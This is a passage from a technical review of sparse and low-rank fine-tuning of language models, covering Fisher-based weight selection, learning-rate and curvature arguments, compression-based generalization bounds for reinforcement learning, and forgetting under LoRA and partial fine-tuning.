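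The norm gives more weight to large gradients than Adam does. If gradients were equal within the top 1% and equal within the remaining 99%, the top group would hold roughly half of the sum of absolute gradients. A mask of these weights would need about twice the learning rate of full fine-tuning, while a random mask of the same size would need 100 times the full fine-tuning rate. This difference of about 50 times fits Ploner and Akbik's result on SST-2, where the best rate for a random subset was 70 times the best rate for the weights with the largest gradients, although they used a different model and a lower density.

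Layers also differ in how sensitive the model's outputs are to their weights. *LAARA* (2026) reports that the trace of the Fisher matrix, which sums this sensitivity over all the weights in a layer, was nearly 100 times larger in layer 11 than in layer 0. It uses such differences to argue against giving every layer the same LoRA rank.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, link the size of a weight's gradient to this sensitivity. For a prompt x and an answer y that the model itself writes, let hᵢ be the derivative of log π(y | x) with respect to weight i. The weight's Fisher score Fᵢ is the average of hᵢ². (The Fisher masks in the supervised experiments used the correct answers from the training data instead.) The gradient of the training objective is the average of a·hᵢ, where the signal a depends on the method. In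 reinforcement learning, a is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|gᵢ| ≤ √(average of a²) · √Fᵢ

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first factor is at most one half, so a weight that barely affects the model's own answers has a small expected gradient no matter which answers are rewarded. In supervised fine-tuning, a is large for answers the model would rarely write, so the bound allows large gradients on many more weights. This fits the finding that supervised training changes most weights and reinforcement learning changes far fewer. The bound covers only one step, and a high Fisher score does not guarantee a large gradient.

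Zhang and colleagues also explain why most Fisher scores are small. At each position in an answer, a weight matters only if changing it affects the scores of the likely next tokens differently. For example, after "She drank a cup of", changing a weight that affects the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally doesn't alter the choice between them. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average sensitivity under the model's own token probabilities was 16% of the value for uniformly random tokens, and it fell to 4% after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

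They then trained this model on maths problems with a variant of GRPO, updating either the weights with the highest initial Fisher scores or random weights. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over four training seeds and, for the random masks, over two masks.

| Density | Highest Fisher scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7 | 23.2 |
| 0.1% | 51.4 | 23.9 |
| 1% | 55.0 | 31.1 |
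| 5% | 56.0 | 47.6 |

The untrained model scored 22.7 and full fine-tuning 56.4. The low scores with random masks are weaker evidence than they appear that the choice of weights matters, because every run used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷. By the first-order argument, 1,000 steps with a random 1% mask at that rate make about as much progress as ten steps of full fine-tuning. The random masks in the Multiple Ticket experiments matched full fine-tuning only at much higher rates, so the low scores here do not show that random weights cannot learn the task.

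Training only the 0.1% of weights selected by a Fisher mask, at the learning rate of full fine-tuning, recovered 85% of full fine-tuning's gain. This would be impossible if each weight contributed equally to progress. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher scores included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% for a random set. After 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning, 73% of the weights in the original top 1% were still in the top 1%. In RLVR, then, a small and fairly stable set of weights accounts for a large share of the gain at ordinary learning rates.

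### Lower curvature and more distant solutions

Sparse masks tolerate high learning rates because freezing weights lowers the steepest curvature of the loss (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives). Xu and Zhang measured this decrease and also found that the trained weights ended up farther from their starting values as masks became sparser, even though fewer weights moved. Freezing weights thus rules out the nearest solutions but leaves more distant ones, which take larger steps or many more steps to reach.

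They prove a version of this for linear regression with d weights and n training examples, where d is much larger than n. Each weight is trainable with probability p. The matrix X holds the examples, y holds the targets, and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each trainable weight and a 0 for each frozen one. The loss is

L(w) = ‖y − XMw‖² / (2n)

and its curvatures are the eigenvalues λᵢ of MXᵀXM, divided by n. If every entry of X lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every eigenvalue satisfies

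|λᵢ − p·λᵢ(XᵀX)| ≤ 2√(2dn³b⁴) + √(2dn²b⁴ · log(1/δ))

(The printed theorem has dn²b⁴ in the denominator of the last term, but the proof leads to the version given here.) Masking therefore multiplies each curvature by about p. The error grows with the square root of d, while the sum of the eigenvalues grows in proportion to d, so the approximation improves with model size.

A mask with density p multiplies the non-zero eigenvalues by about p. Gradient descent converges from every starting point exactly when the learning rate is below 2n/λ₁, so the mask allows a rate about 1/p times as high. If the targets contain random noise with variance σ², the expected squared length of the solution is at least the sum of σ²/λᵢ over the non-zero eigenvalues, and this lower bound is also about 1/p times as high.

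In this linear model, as the mask gets sparser, the highest stable learning rate grows as fast as the learning rate the mask needs. So sparse masks should never become too unstable to train, and should fail only when they have too few trainable weights to fit the data. The best learning rates followed this pattern on OPT-13b but not in the RLVR experiments.

The theorem is also too loose to cover the sparsest masks. For 1.3 billion weights and 1,000 examples, its error term is as large as the largest possible value of p·λ₁(XᵀX) once the density drops to about 0.25%, and random masks worked at densities far below that. The fall in curvature is better evidence for the explanation than the theorem, because Xu and Zhang measured it in the language models themselves.

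### The Fisher-matrix argument

Adewuyi and colleagues give a different explanation, which concerns the model's outputs. It starts from the full Fisher information matrix F. The diagonal of F holds the Fisher scores of single weights, and the other entries show how the effects of two weights combine. A small update Δ changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½·ΔᵀFΔ. The argument rests on three assumptions:

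- **Small steps.** Each training step changes the outputs by at most some small KL divergence K, and the length of the update is proportional to √K. The experiments had no explicit KL penalty, so Adewuyi and colleagues rely on the finding of Zhu and colleagues that clipping and training on freshly sampled answers limit each step anyway.
- **Low effective rank.** A small number r of F's eigenvectors, the independent directions in weight space, account for nearly all of its total variance. Movement in any other direction hardly changes the outputs.
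- **Spread-out eigenvectors.** No single weight dominates any of the r directions. Formally, no entry of an eigenvector exceeds μ/√d, where d is the number of weights and μ is a constant.

If these conditions hold, only the r numbers describing an update's movement along the leading directions matter. Reproducing them with k trainable weights means solving r equations in k unknowns. As in the toy problem with ten groups of 100 weights, a solution generally exists once k is at least r. Almost any k weights will do, because every weight has a small part in every direction. Two masks with no weights in common can therefore have the same effect on the outputs.

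The mathematics also shows what a sparse mask costs. Let V be the d × r matrix of leading eigenvectors, and let c = VᵀΔ be the r numbers to reproduce. Let V_S contain only the k rows of V that belong to trainable weights. The shortest sparse update with the same effect is

Δ_S = V_S (V_SᵀV_S)⁻¹ c

and its squared length is cᵀ(V_SᵀV_S)⁻¹c. For a random mask, V_SᵀV_S is close to k/d times the identity matrix, so the squared length is about (d/k)·‖c‖². It grows by a factor of one over the density. At 1% density, the update must be ten times as long as the shortest full update. Since it is spread over a hundredth of the weights, each of them has to move about 100 times as far. This is the same factor as in the first-order argument, although the derivation does not involve Adam.

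Adewuyi and colleagues' proof that the remaining directions can be ignored requires a short update, but a mask at 0.01% density needs one 100 times as long, which weakens the proof. The proof also assumes that the largest of the remaining eigenvalues is no greater than their average. This inequality is backwards, because the largest value in a set is always at least as large as the average.

The conclusion could still be true if the unwanted part of a sparse update is spread evenly over the remaining directions. Its effect on the outputs, relative to the intended effect, is then about r/k times the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by the sum of the leading ones. This is negligible when k is much larger than r.

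### Why the threshold is so far above the effective rank

To estimate r, Adewuyi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the sorting task for 150 steps and saved the gradient of all 490 million weights at every step. The full Fisher matrix would be too large to store, so they computed the 150 × 150 matrix of dot products between the saved gradients, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the large matrix built from those gradients. About 44 directions accounted for nearly all the variance. They say this explains why performance falls sharply below a density of about 0.01%.

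But 0.01% of this model is 49,000 weights, about 1,100 times as many as the 44 directions. If r were 44 and the other assumptions held, masks with a few hundred weights should have worked. Several factors, possibly together, could explain the gap.

The estimate of r is probably too low. It comes from 150 gradients, so it could not have exceeded 150. Each gradient is also an average over a batch of answers, weighted by reward, while the Fisher matrix F is built from the separate gradients of individual answers. Averaging cancels much of the variation between answers that F measures. The true effective rank could be in the thousands, and it could differ in other models and tasks. Gradients from individual answers would give a better estimate.

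The low estimate is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning makes changes of nearly full rank to weight matrices. Strict rank includes even negligible directions. It also describes the change within a single matrix, while the estimate of 44 is a number of directions in the weight space of the whole model. One complete update is a single direction in that space, whatever the rank of the change to each matrix.

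The eigenvectors may also be less spread out than the argument assumes. Adewuyi and colleagues call the assumption plausible but did not test it, and the uneven gradients and the success of Fisher masks both count against it. According to standard results on random sampling, a mask needs roughly μ²·r·log r weights, where μ measures how concentrated the eigenvectors are. For r = 44, the requirement is about 170 weights if the eigenvectors are perfectly even (μ = 1), about 17,000 if they are concentrated evenly in 1% of the weights (μ² = 100), and about 170,000 if they are concentrated evenly in 0.1%. The observed threshold in the smaller models, between 49,000 and 247,000 weights, lies in or near this range. Nobody has measured the eigenvectors of these models, so the match may be a coincidence.

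Adewuyi and colleagues also give their own, looser sampling bound, which requires k to grow with r² rather than r·log r. With all unknown constants set to 1 and a confidence of 99%, it requires about 36,000 weights. This is also close to the observed threshold, but the result depends entirely on the choice of constants.

Finally, the argument treats the model as nearly linear in its weights, which fails when single weights move a long way. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so a weight could move by at most about 0.0001 in 100 steps. At 0.01% density, the first-order argument implies a rate of 0.01, which would let a weight move by up to 1. For a weight that starts at 0.01, that is 100 times its size, and the gradient at the starting point no longer describes the effect of the change. At 1% density, the same weight could move by at most 0.01, enough to double it. Masks with 49,000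 weights might therefore still contain a solution, and training them for ten times as many steps at a tenth of the rate would help to test this.

Zhang and colleagues' results also limit what the Fisher-matrix argument can explain. If the eigenvectors were spread evenly, all weights would have similar Fisher scores, and selecting the highest-scoring ones would help little at any learning rate. In the experiments, however, the selected masks worked at a learning rate where random masks of the same size barely learned. The low-rank part of the argument can still hold, because a random mask reaches every important direction if it contains enough of the sensitive weights. It then needs many more than r weights.

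### Stability of the trained model

The arguments so far concern whether a subset can fit the training task. In *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022) ask why a model with few trainable weights can also do well on new examples. They measure stability, which is how much the loss on a training example changes when that example is left out of training. A stable model depends little on any one example, so it is less likely to overfit.

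Their proof replaces the hard rule that frozen weights cannot change with a penalty on changing them. Averaged over random masks with density p, the penalty is (1 − p)·‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls every weight back towards its pretrained value. The expected change in loss is then at most

2ρ² / ((Λ_min + 2(1 − p))·n)

where n is the number of training examples, ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, and Λ_min is the smallest curvature of the loss at the solution. The bound becomes tighter as p falls. It depends on the density and does not depend on which weights are trainable, which seems to support the claim that only the number matters.

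However, the bound is of little use for comparing very sparse masks. Lowering the density from 100% to 1% raises the term 2(1 − p) from 0 to 1.98, and lowering it further to 0.01% raises it only to 1.9998. Random masks succeed at 1% and can fail at 0.01%, but the bound is practically the same. Fu and colleagues note that the bound flattens, and they attribute the drop in performance at very low densities to higher training error, which is a separate term in their generalization bound. The formula also doesn't depend on which parameters are selected, because the proof averages over all random masks before deriving the bound, so it cannot show whether individual masks differ.

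In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on seven language-understanding tasks, with ten seeds per method. Random masks at 0.5% density scored 74.55 on average, and full fine-tuning scored 74.78. The average standard deviation between seeds was 2.46 for random masks and 2.60 for full fine-tuning, so training fewer weights made the results only slightly more stable. Their own selection rule did better, with an average score of 77.12 and a standard deviation of 1.51. They do not report the learning rates, so part of the rule's advantage over random masks may again come from learning-rate tuning.

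The rule follows from a second-order approximation of the loss in which each weight has its own curvature hᵢ and does not interact with the others. Training weight i then lowers the loss by gᵢ²/(2hᵢ), and the best mask contains the weights with the largest reductions. Because the curvatures take a lot of computation, Fu and colleagues rank the weights by gᵢ² alone.

This approximation is useful for ranking weights, but it cannot explain why random masks work. If weights did not interact, trainable weights could not compensate for frozen ones, and a random 0.5% mask could achieve only about 0.5% of the possible reduction in loss. Yet the random masks in the same experiment came within a quarter of a point of full fine-tuning. Weights must therefore be able to compensate for one another, which requires the interactions that the approximation omits and the Fisher-matrix argument relies on.

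## Generalization bounds that count bits

Fu and colleagues' stability bound depends on the share of the weights that training may change. Other bounds depend on the number of bits needed to record the change that training made. These bounds put the number of trained parameters and the choice of which ones to train on the same scale, because recording either one takes bits.

### What a bound promises

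A model that solves 70% of its training problems may solve a smaller share of new ones because it memorized some of the answers. A generalization bound limits this drop. With high probability over the random draw of the training problems, accuracy on new problems from the same source is at least the training accuracy minus a penalty. If the penalty exceeds the training accuracy, the bound guarantees nothing, and researchers call it vacuous.

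The simplest bound comes from counting the models that training could have produced. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses this argument to explain why AI research agents overfit their validation data so little. It has three steps:

1. Take a single model, chosen before anyone has seen the m training problems. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, its training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²).
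2. Suppose that a file of C bits can describe any model that training can produce. There are then at most 2^C such models, and the probability that at least one of them is off by more than t is at most 2^C · exp(−2mt²).
3. Set this probability equal to δ, the accepted risk of error (usually 5%), and solve for t.

The result is

penalty = √((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

The penalty covers all 2^C models at once, so it doesn't matter how training found the one it produced.

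This bound is useless for a large model if it counts all the weights. At 16 bits each, 490 million weights give C = 7.8 billion. With 456,285 training problems, the penalty is 77, while accuracy cannot exceed 1. Older complexity measures fail for a related reason, because they cover every function a network can represent. According to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), large networks can fit even random labels, so a bound that covers all these functions must allow for complete memorization.

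### Short descriptions

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, applied the counting argument to compressed networks. If a much simpler network makes nearly the same predictions on the training data as the trained one, the simpler network has a small C and a useful bound. Its description can use a "helper string", which is anything fixed before looking at the training data and whose bits aren't counted. In fine-tuning, the pretrained model can serve as the helper string, so C only has to cover the change that fine-tuning makes.

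An 8,000-bit change to a model is too small to store the answers to 456,285 problems. If it still lets the model solve many more of them, it must rely on something the problems have in common, which new problems of the same kind should share.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used ordinary compression tools to shrink trained networks. The compressed file stores the positions of the weights that remain after pruning, a codebook of allowed values, and each remaining weight's codebook entry. For the digit classifier LeNet-5, they kept 1.5% of 431,000 weights at 4 bits each. These values take about 3.2 KiB, but the whole file takes 8.1 KiB, so the positions probably account for most of the rest. The resulting bound is loose, guaranteeing a test error below 46%. On ImageNet, the guarantee was an error below 96.5%, compared with 99.9%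 for guessing.

The researchers also tested the reverse connection by training networks on images with partly random labels and then pruning the networks. The more random the labels were, the faster training accuracy fell as pruning became severe. Memorizing labels therefore seems to take more bits than learning regularities.

Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning. A model trained in a random subspace is fully described by its d trained numbers, the pretrained weights and the random seed. The pretrained weights and the seed belong to the helper string, so the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most a term of order √(d/m), regardless of the model's size.

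The constants matter in practice. At 16 bits per number, RoBERTa-Large's 207 dimensions and 3,700 examples on MRPC give a penalty of about 0.56, which is too large to be useful when there are only two possible answers. On QQP, its 774 dimensions and 363,000 examples give about 0.11. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that the bound applies only to models trained in the subspace, so it does not cover ordinary fine-tuning.

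*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first informative bounds for language models trained from scratch. LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds on the share of wrongly predicted tokens. The best bounds came from using a random projection to compute all the entries of the LoRA matrices from a shorter list of trained numbers, as *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) describes.

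### A bound for reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues, who build their updates with TinyLoRA, produced the first non-vacuous bounds for RLVR. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model samples its answers, so it can pass or fail the same problem by chance. They solve this by drawing the random numbers in advance. For each token, the program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total, which selects each candidate with the same probability as ordinary sampling. Once the random numbers are fixed, the answer depends only on the problem and the model, so the counting argument applies.

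Their theorem covers m training problems with n sampled answers each. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − Δ·(1 + 1/√n)·√((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

Here R is the expected reward on new problems, R̂ is the average reward on the training problems, C is the size of the update file in bits, and Δ is the range of the reward, which is 1 when an answer is either right or wrong. The term 2·ln C lets the bound cover files of different lengths, and the factor 1 + 1/√n accounts for scoring only a limited number of answers to each problem.

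A useful bound needs a small file and a high reward at the same time. Zhu and colleagues get both in three stages, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights:

1. They train a teacher with RLVR, using LoRA at rank 64.
2. They distil the teacher into a student. The student writes answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's TinyLoRA update has 16 coefficients for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total.
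3. They round every coefficient to one of five values.

For maths, the file contains 7,726 bits, of which 7,642 record which of the five values each coefficient takes, 80 record the values themselves and 4 record the number of values, which the researchers chose from ten options. The square root in the theorem is therefore 0.077, and with 64 answers per problem the penalty is 0.086. Zhu and colleagues measured the reward on 4,096 randomly drawn problems instead of all 456,285, which adds another 0.022.

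The next table shows the total penalty that their formula gives in each domain, for a right-or-wrong reward and δ = 5%.

| Domain | Training problems | File size (bits) | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

These values agree with the reported results. The guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so the bound shows that what the model learned in fine-tuning carries over to new problems. The largest gain is probably on Text-to-SQL, where the model writes database queries. The base model solves only about 5% of these tasks, and the checker requires a strict output format, so part of that gain may come from learning the format.

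### What it costs to name the trained parameters

Anything fixed before training adds no bits to the file. Zhu and colleagues chose the list of adapted matrices and the seed for TinyLoRA's random matrices in advance, and the singular directions are computed from the pretrained weights. A random mask drawn from a seed fixed in advance also adds no bits. Even picking the best of twenty random masks after seeing the results would add only about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20).

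A mask selected using the training data takes far more bits to describe. Specifying an arbitrary 1% of 490 million weights takes up to about 40 million bits, or 8 bits per selected weight. The trained values themselves, rounded to five levels, would take only 11 million bits.

The next table gives the main part of the penalty, √(C·ln 2 / 2m), for m = 456,285 problems. The masks are for the model with 490 million weights. Except in the first row, the calculation assumes that training still works with values rounded to five levels, or 2.3 bits each.

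| What the file describes | Bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA student (maths) | 7,726 | 0.08 |
| Random mask, 0.05% | 0.57 million | 0.66 |
| Selected mask, 0.05% | 3.6 million | 1.7 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, 3 million parameters | 7 million | 2.3 |
| Random mask, 1% | 11 million | 2.9 |
| Selected mask, 1% | 51 million | 6.2 |

At a density of 0.05%, the lowest at which random masks did well in RLVR, a very accurate model would still have a weak guarantee with a random mask but none with an arbitrary selected mask. At 1%, neither mask would give a guarantee, because the values alone take too many bits. The LoRA row is consistent with an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which ordinary LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

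28 bits are enough to record any subset of 28 layers, so choosing the best layers after looking at the data barely loosens the bounds. A selection rule that uses only the pretrained weights or pretraining text adds no bits, even if it selects individual weights. The bounds loosen only when the choice depends on the training data, so they give random choices no advantage over good rules fixed in advance. They don't show which choice gives the highest training reward.

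File size is also only an upper limit on what an update has memorized. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained LoRA adapters on random token sequences, which a model can only learn by storing them. On a small model, the adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. With about 37,000 parameters in each case, LoRA on the MLP matrices stored 3.06 bits per parameter and LoRA on the attention matrices stored 2.03, although a bound based on file size would be about the same for both.

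In ordinary fine-tuning, adapters used very little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. At equal accuracy, the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples after supervised fine-tuning and 57 after GRPO. When they planted secret codes in another training set, the adapter stored 92% of the bits of two-digit codes after supervised fine-tuning. It stored none after GRPO, because the model rarely guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded for it.

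Compression experiments show that which parts of an update are kept can also matter. On Mistral-7B, David and colleagues compressed the same trained LoRA to about one bit per value in two ways. A uniform code kept 86% of the gain from fine-tuning. A code that minimized the numerical error in the weights had a slightly smaller error but kept only 3% of the gain, partly because it removed rows that were small but important for the model's behaviour.

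### Unused problems and compressed students

All these bounds apply only to new problems from the same source as the training problems. For other sources, Zhu and colleagues prove a separate bound, which needs labelled problems from the new source. This bound does not depend on file size, because the model was fixed before anyone tested it on those problems.

The same reasoning makes an ordinary held-out test more precise than the compression bound. With 4,096 held-out maths problems, Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a penalty of about 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the compression bound. The compression bound is therefore more interesting as an explanation of why fine-tuning generalizes than as a way to certify a model.

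One weakness of this explanation is that the final teacher and student cannot have memorized answers to about 94% of the 456,285 maths problems, however large their updates were. Each training stage ran for 200 steps with 64 problems per step, so they were trained on at most 25,600 problems. If m were 25,600, the theorem would give a penalty of about 0.36 even before accounting for sampling.

The guarantee also covers only the compressed student, which kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and not the teacher itself. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) raise a related objection to the tight bounds for image classifiers in the 2022 paper, which claimed that compression alone can explain much of generalization. They found that compression left a large training error, and that the complexity term barely changed as the training set grew, on both an easy dataset and a harder one. A tight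 bound may therefore reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalizes. TinyLoRA is open to the same objection, because the student's file cannot exceed 12,036 bits however large the training set is.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that researchers still debate whether simplicity explains generalization in large networks. They count how many more bits it takes to encode the training labels block by block, each with a model trained only on the earlier blocks, than to encode them all with the final model. This measure doesn't require compressing the weights, and its correlations with generalization error were above 0.9 on two image datasets.

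### A small change can need a larger search

When Zhu and colleagues trained the TinyLoRA update with RLVR and no teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average. The theorem's penalty does not depend on how training found the update, so the teacher's rank-64 LoRA does not increase it, even though its file is on average 14,796 times as large as the student's. Training may therefore need more parameters to find a solution than are needed to store it.

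However, the teacher's size was not the only difference in this comparison. The student also received a signal at every token instead of one score per answer, which Zhu and colleagues consider the main advantage, and the teacher's training was in addition to the student's. Distilling from a teacher also restricted to TinyLoRA would show how much the larger search space contributes.

David and colleagues provide more direct evidence, although their training data contained deliberately mismatched explanations. They trained adapters at several ranks and compressed them all to rank 1 with one bit per value. Adapters trained at higher ranks recovered more accuracy after compression, even though all the compressed files had the same format. A rank sweep, which trains each small adapter directly, can therefore overestimate how many parameters a solution needs.

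## Effects outside the trained task

Nearly all the comparisons so far scored models on their training task or a closely related one. Two models that score the same on these tasks can still differ in their other abilities and in how they behave. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities forgetting.

### Subsets of equal size that forget different amounts

Ploner and Akbik took the RoBERTa-base models from their comparison of subsets, each fine-tuned on one of four tasks, and ran three further tests:

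1. They froze the model and trained a new output head to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text, which is close to what RoBERTa did in pretraining. They retrained the head because fine-tuning might only have rotated or rescaled the model's internal representations without losing any information.
2. They trained all the weights on a second task.
3. They trained only a new classifier for the second task and kept the rest of the model frozen.

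The table gives average differences in points out of 100. The trained-task column compares each method with full fine-tuning. The other columns compare each fine-tuned model with the pretrained model on the same test.

| What the first fine-tuning trained | Trained task | Hidden words | Second task, all weights | Second task, classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0 | −5.8 | −0.2 | +4.2 |
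| Largest changes in a full run, trained again | −1.2 | −6.1 | −0.5 | +5.4 |
| Random subset | −1.3 | −6.8 | −0.5 | +3.9 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | −0.8 | −7.4 | −2.7 | +0.1 |
| Task gradients discounted by pretraining gradients | −1.2 | −11.4 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Largest gradients on the task | −1.5 | −11.6 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Bias terms | −1.6 | −12.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Largest gradients on pretraining text | −1.7 | −14.7 | −0.5 | −2.3 |

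The subsets were about the same size and scored within 0.6 points of each other on the trained task. But the gradient-based subsets and the bias terms lost about twice as much on hidden words as the random subset, which did nearly as well as full fine-tuning. At this size, the choice of weights affected forgetting but had little effect on the trained task.

Ploner and Akbik attribute the damage to the small number of trained weights, each of which has to change a lot. This can't explain why random subsets of the same size lost only half as much. More likely, weights with large gradients also strongly affect what the model could already do. The weights with the largest gradients on pretraining text did the most damage, as this would predict. But discounting those gradients barely helped, possibly because the rule divides by one plus the pretraining score, which stays close to one if most scores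 are far below one.

The damage was mostly reversible. When all the weights could change again, every subset ended within half a point of the pretrained model's result. LoRA lost more, 2.7 points, but the margin of error is 2.9. The differences when only the classifier was trained are also uncertain, with margins of about three to four points.

The models with the smallest gaps between training and test scores forgot the most. The gap was less than one point for the gradient-based subsets and bias terms, compared with 2.5 for random subsets and 4.0 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with an L2 penalty, which discourages large values, froze no weights but lost less than LoRA or any subset, both on hidden words (2.9 points) and on the trained task (0.3 points).

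### Freezing half of a larger model

Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HFT*, found that the chat version of Llama 2 answered factual questions much worse than the pretrained model. Resetting half of the chat model's weight matrices to their pretrained values restored much of the lost factual knowledge, with little loss of general ability.

They then froze half of the weights during training, a method they call half fine-tuning. In each layer, they randomly chose two of the four attention matrices and one or two of the three MLP matrices to train. The next table shows the results of training on Tülu V2, an instruction dataset. The general score averages six tests, including maths and programming, and the factual score averages three sets of questions.

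| Model | What is trained | General abilities | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Nothing | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| | All weights | 41.0 | 14.7 |
| | Half | 42.9 | 18.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Nothing | 45.0 | 15.7 |
| | All weights | 47.2 | 4.9 |
| | Half | 50.1 | 7.8 |

Training half of the weights gave better scores on both measures than training all of them. Freezing weights can also slow training, which by itself reduces forgetting, but the higher general scores suggest that the models were not undertrained.

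The factual scores may overstate how much knowledge the models lost. An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can be marked wrong on facts it has retained. The larger pretrained model also scored below the smaller one, which suggests the test is sensitive to the form of the answer.

Hui and colleagues varied the share of trainable parameters in steps of about 10%. As the share grew, factual scores fell and general abilities rose slowly. The number of trained parameters therefore affected forgetting more than it affected the abilities training was meant to improve.

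They also used TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks, to compare three ways of choosing the half, and picked a new half for each task. The model was the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2.

| What is trained | Overall performance | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 45.7 | −10.2% |
| Matrices chosen at random from the whole model | 46.9 | −9.2% |
| Every other layer | 47.9 | −8.3% |
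| Half of each kind of matrix in every layer | 51.3 | −5.6% |

All three halves beat full fine-tuning, the worst by only 1.2 points, and Hui and colleagues therefore call the method insensitive to the selection. But the best half beat the worst by 4.4 points. The halves were about the same size, so their arrangement probably accounts for most of the benefit, unless the random draw of matrices caused much of the difference. The half spread most evenly over the network worked best, as with random masks.

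### LoRA and intruder dimensions

To measure forgetting in the Llama-2-7B models they had trained on code and maths, Biderman and colleagues averaged the models' scores on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python files, the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7 and the fully fine-tuned model 54.5. After training on mathematical web pages, the scores were nearly equal (61.6 and 61.3).

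A model that learns less will usually forget less, so forgetting is best compared between models that learned equally well. On the code question-and-answer set, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming test and still forgot less. But on the maths question-and-answer set, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Weight decay and dropout did not reduce forgetting on the code set.

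Biderman and colleagues also measured the variety of the code models' answers by sampling 50 programs per problem and counting the distinct ones. The pretrained model produced the most distinct programs, the LoRA model fewer, and the fully fine-tuned model the fewest.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, traced much of LoRA's forgetting to a structural change in the weight matrices. They looked for new singular directions in three steps:

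1. Split the matrix into its singular directions before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take each of the ten strongest directions afterwards and compute its cosine similarity with every direction in the pretrained matrix.
3. If even the highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, call the direction an intruder dimension.

An intruder can differ from every pretrained direction even though these directions span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.016 with each pretrained direction.

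Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders because it only slightly adjusted the existing directions. LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions, and a strong enough one adds a new direction to the matrix. In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths had none.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 model trained on maths, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down a pretrained direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. So the intruders caused much of the forgetting and contributed little to the task.

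Forgetting depended on training settings as well as on the number and location of trained parameters. LoRA models of the same rank reached similar task accuracy whether α, the constant in LoRA's multiplier, was 8 or twice the rank, but they forgot more when it was 8. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. When a study tests each method at only one setting, the differences in forgetting it finds may therefore come from the settings.

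LoRA's advantage also disappeared over a sequence of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next task. LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst, because each task added its own intruders. Hui and colleagues saw a larger gap on TRACE, where scores on earlier tasks fell by 45% with LoRA and by 10% with full fine-tuning.

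More recent work tries to reduce LoRA's forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA substantially lowered scores on the model's earlier abilities, and that a penalty on changes to the LoRA weights recovered about four points. *Least but not Last* (2026) varied which singular directions of the pretrained matrix an adapter starts from. In one set of experiments, starting from the strongest directions, as PiSSA does, gave an accuracy of 93.3 and forgetting of 4.6 points. Starting from much weaker directions gave a similar accuracy, 93.7, but reduced forgetting to 2.1 points.

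### Forgetting in reinforcement learning

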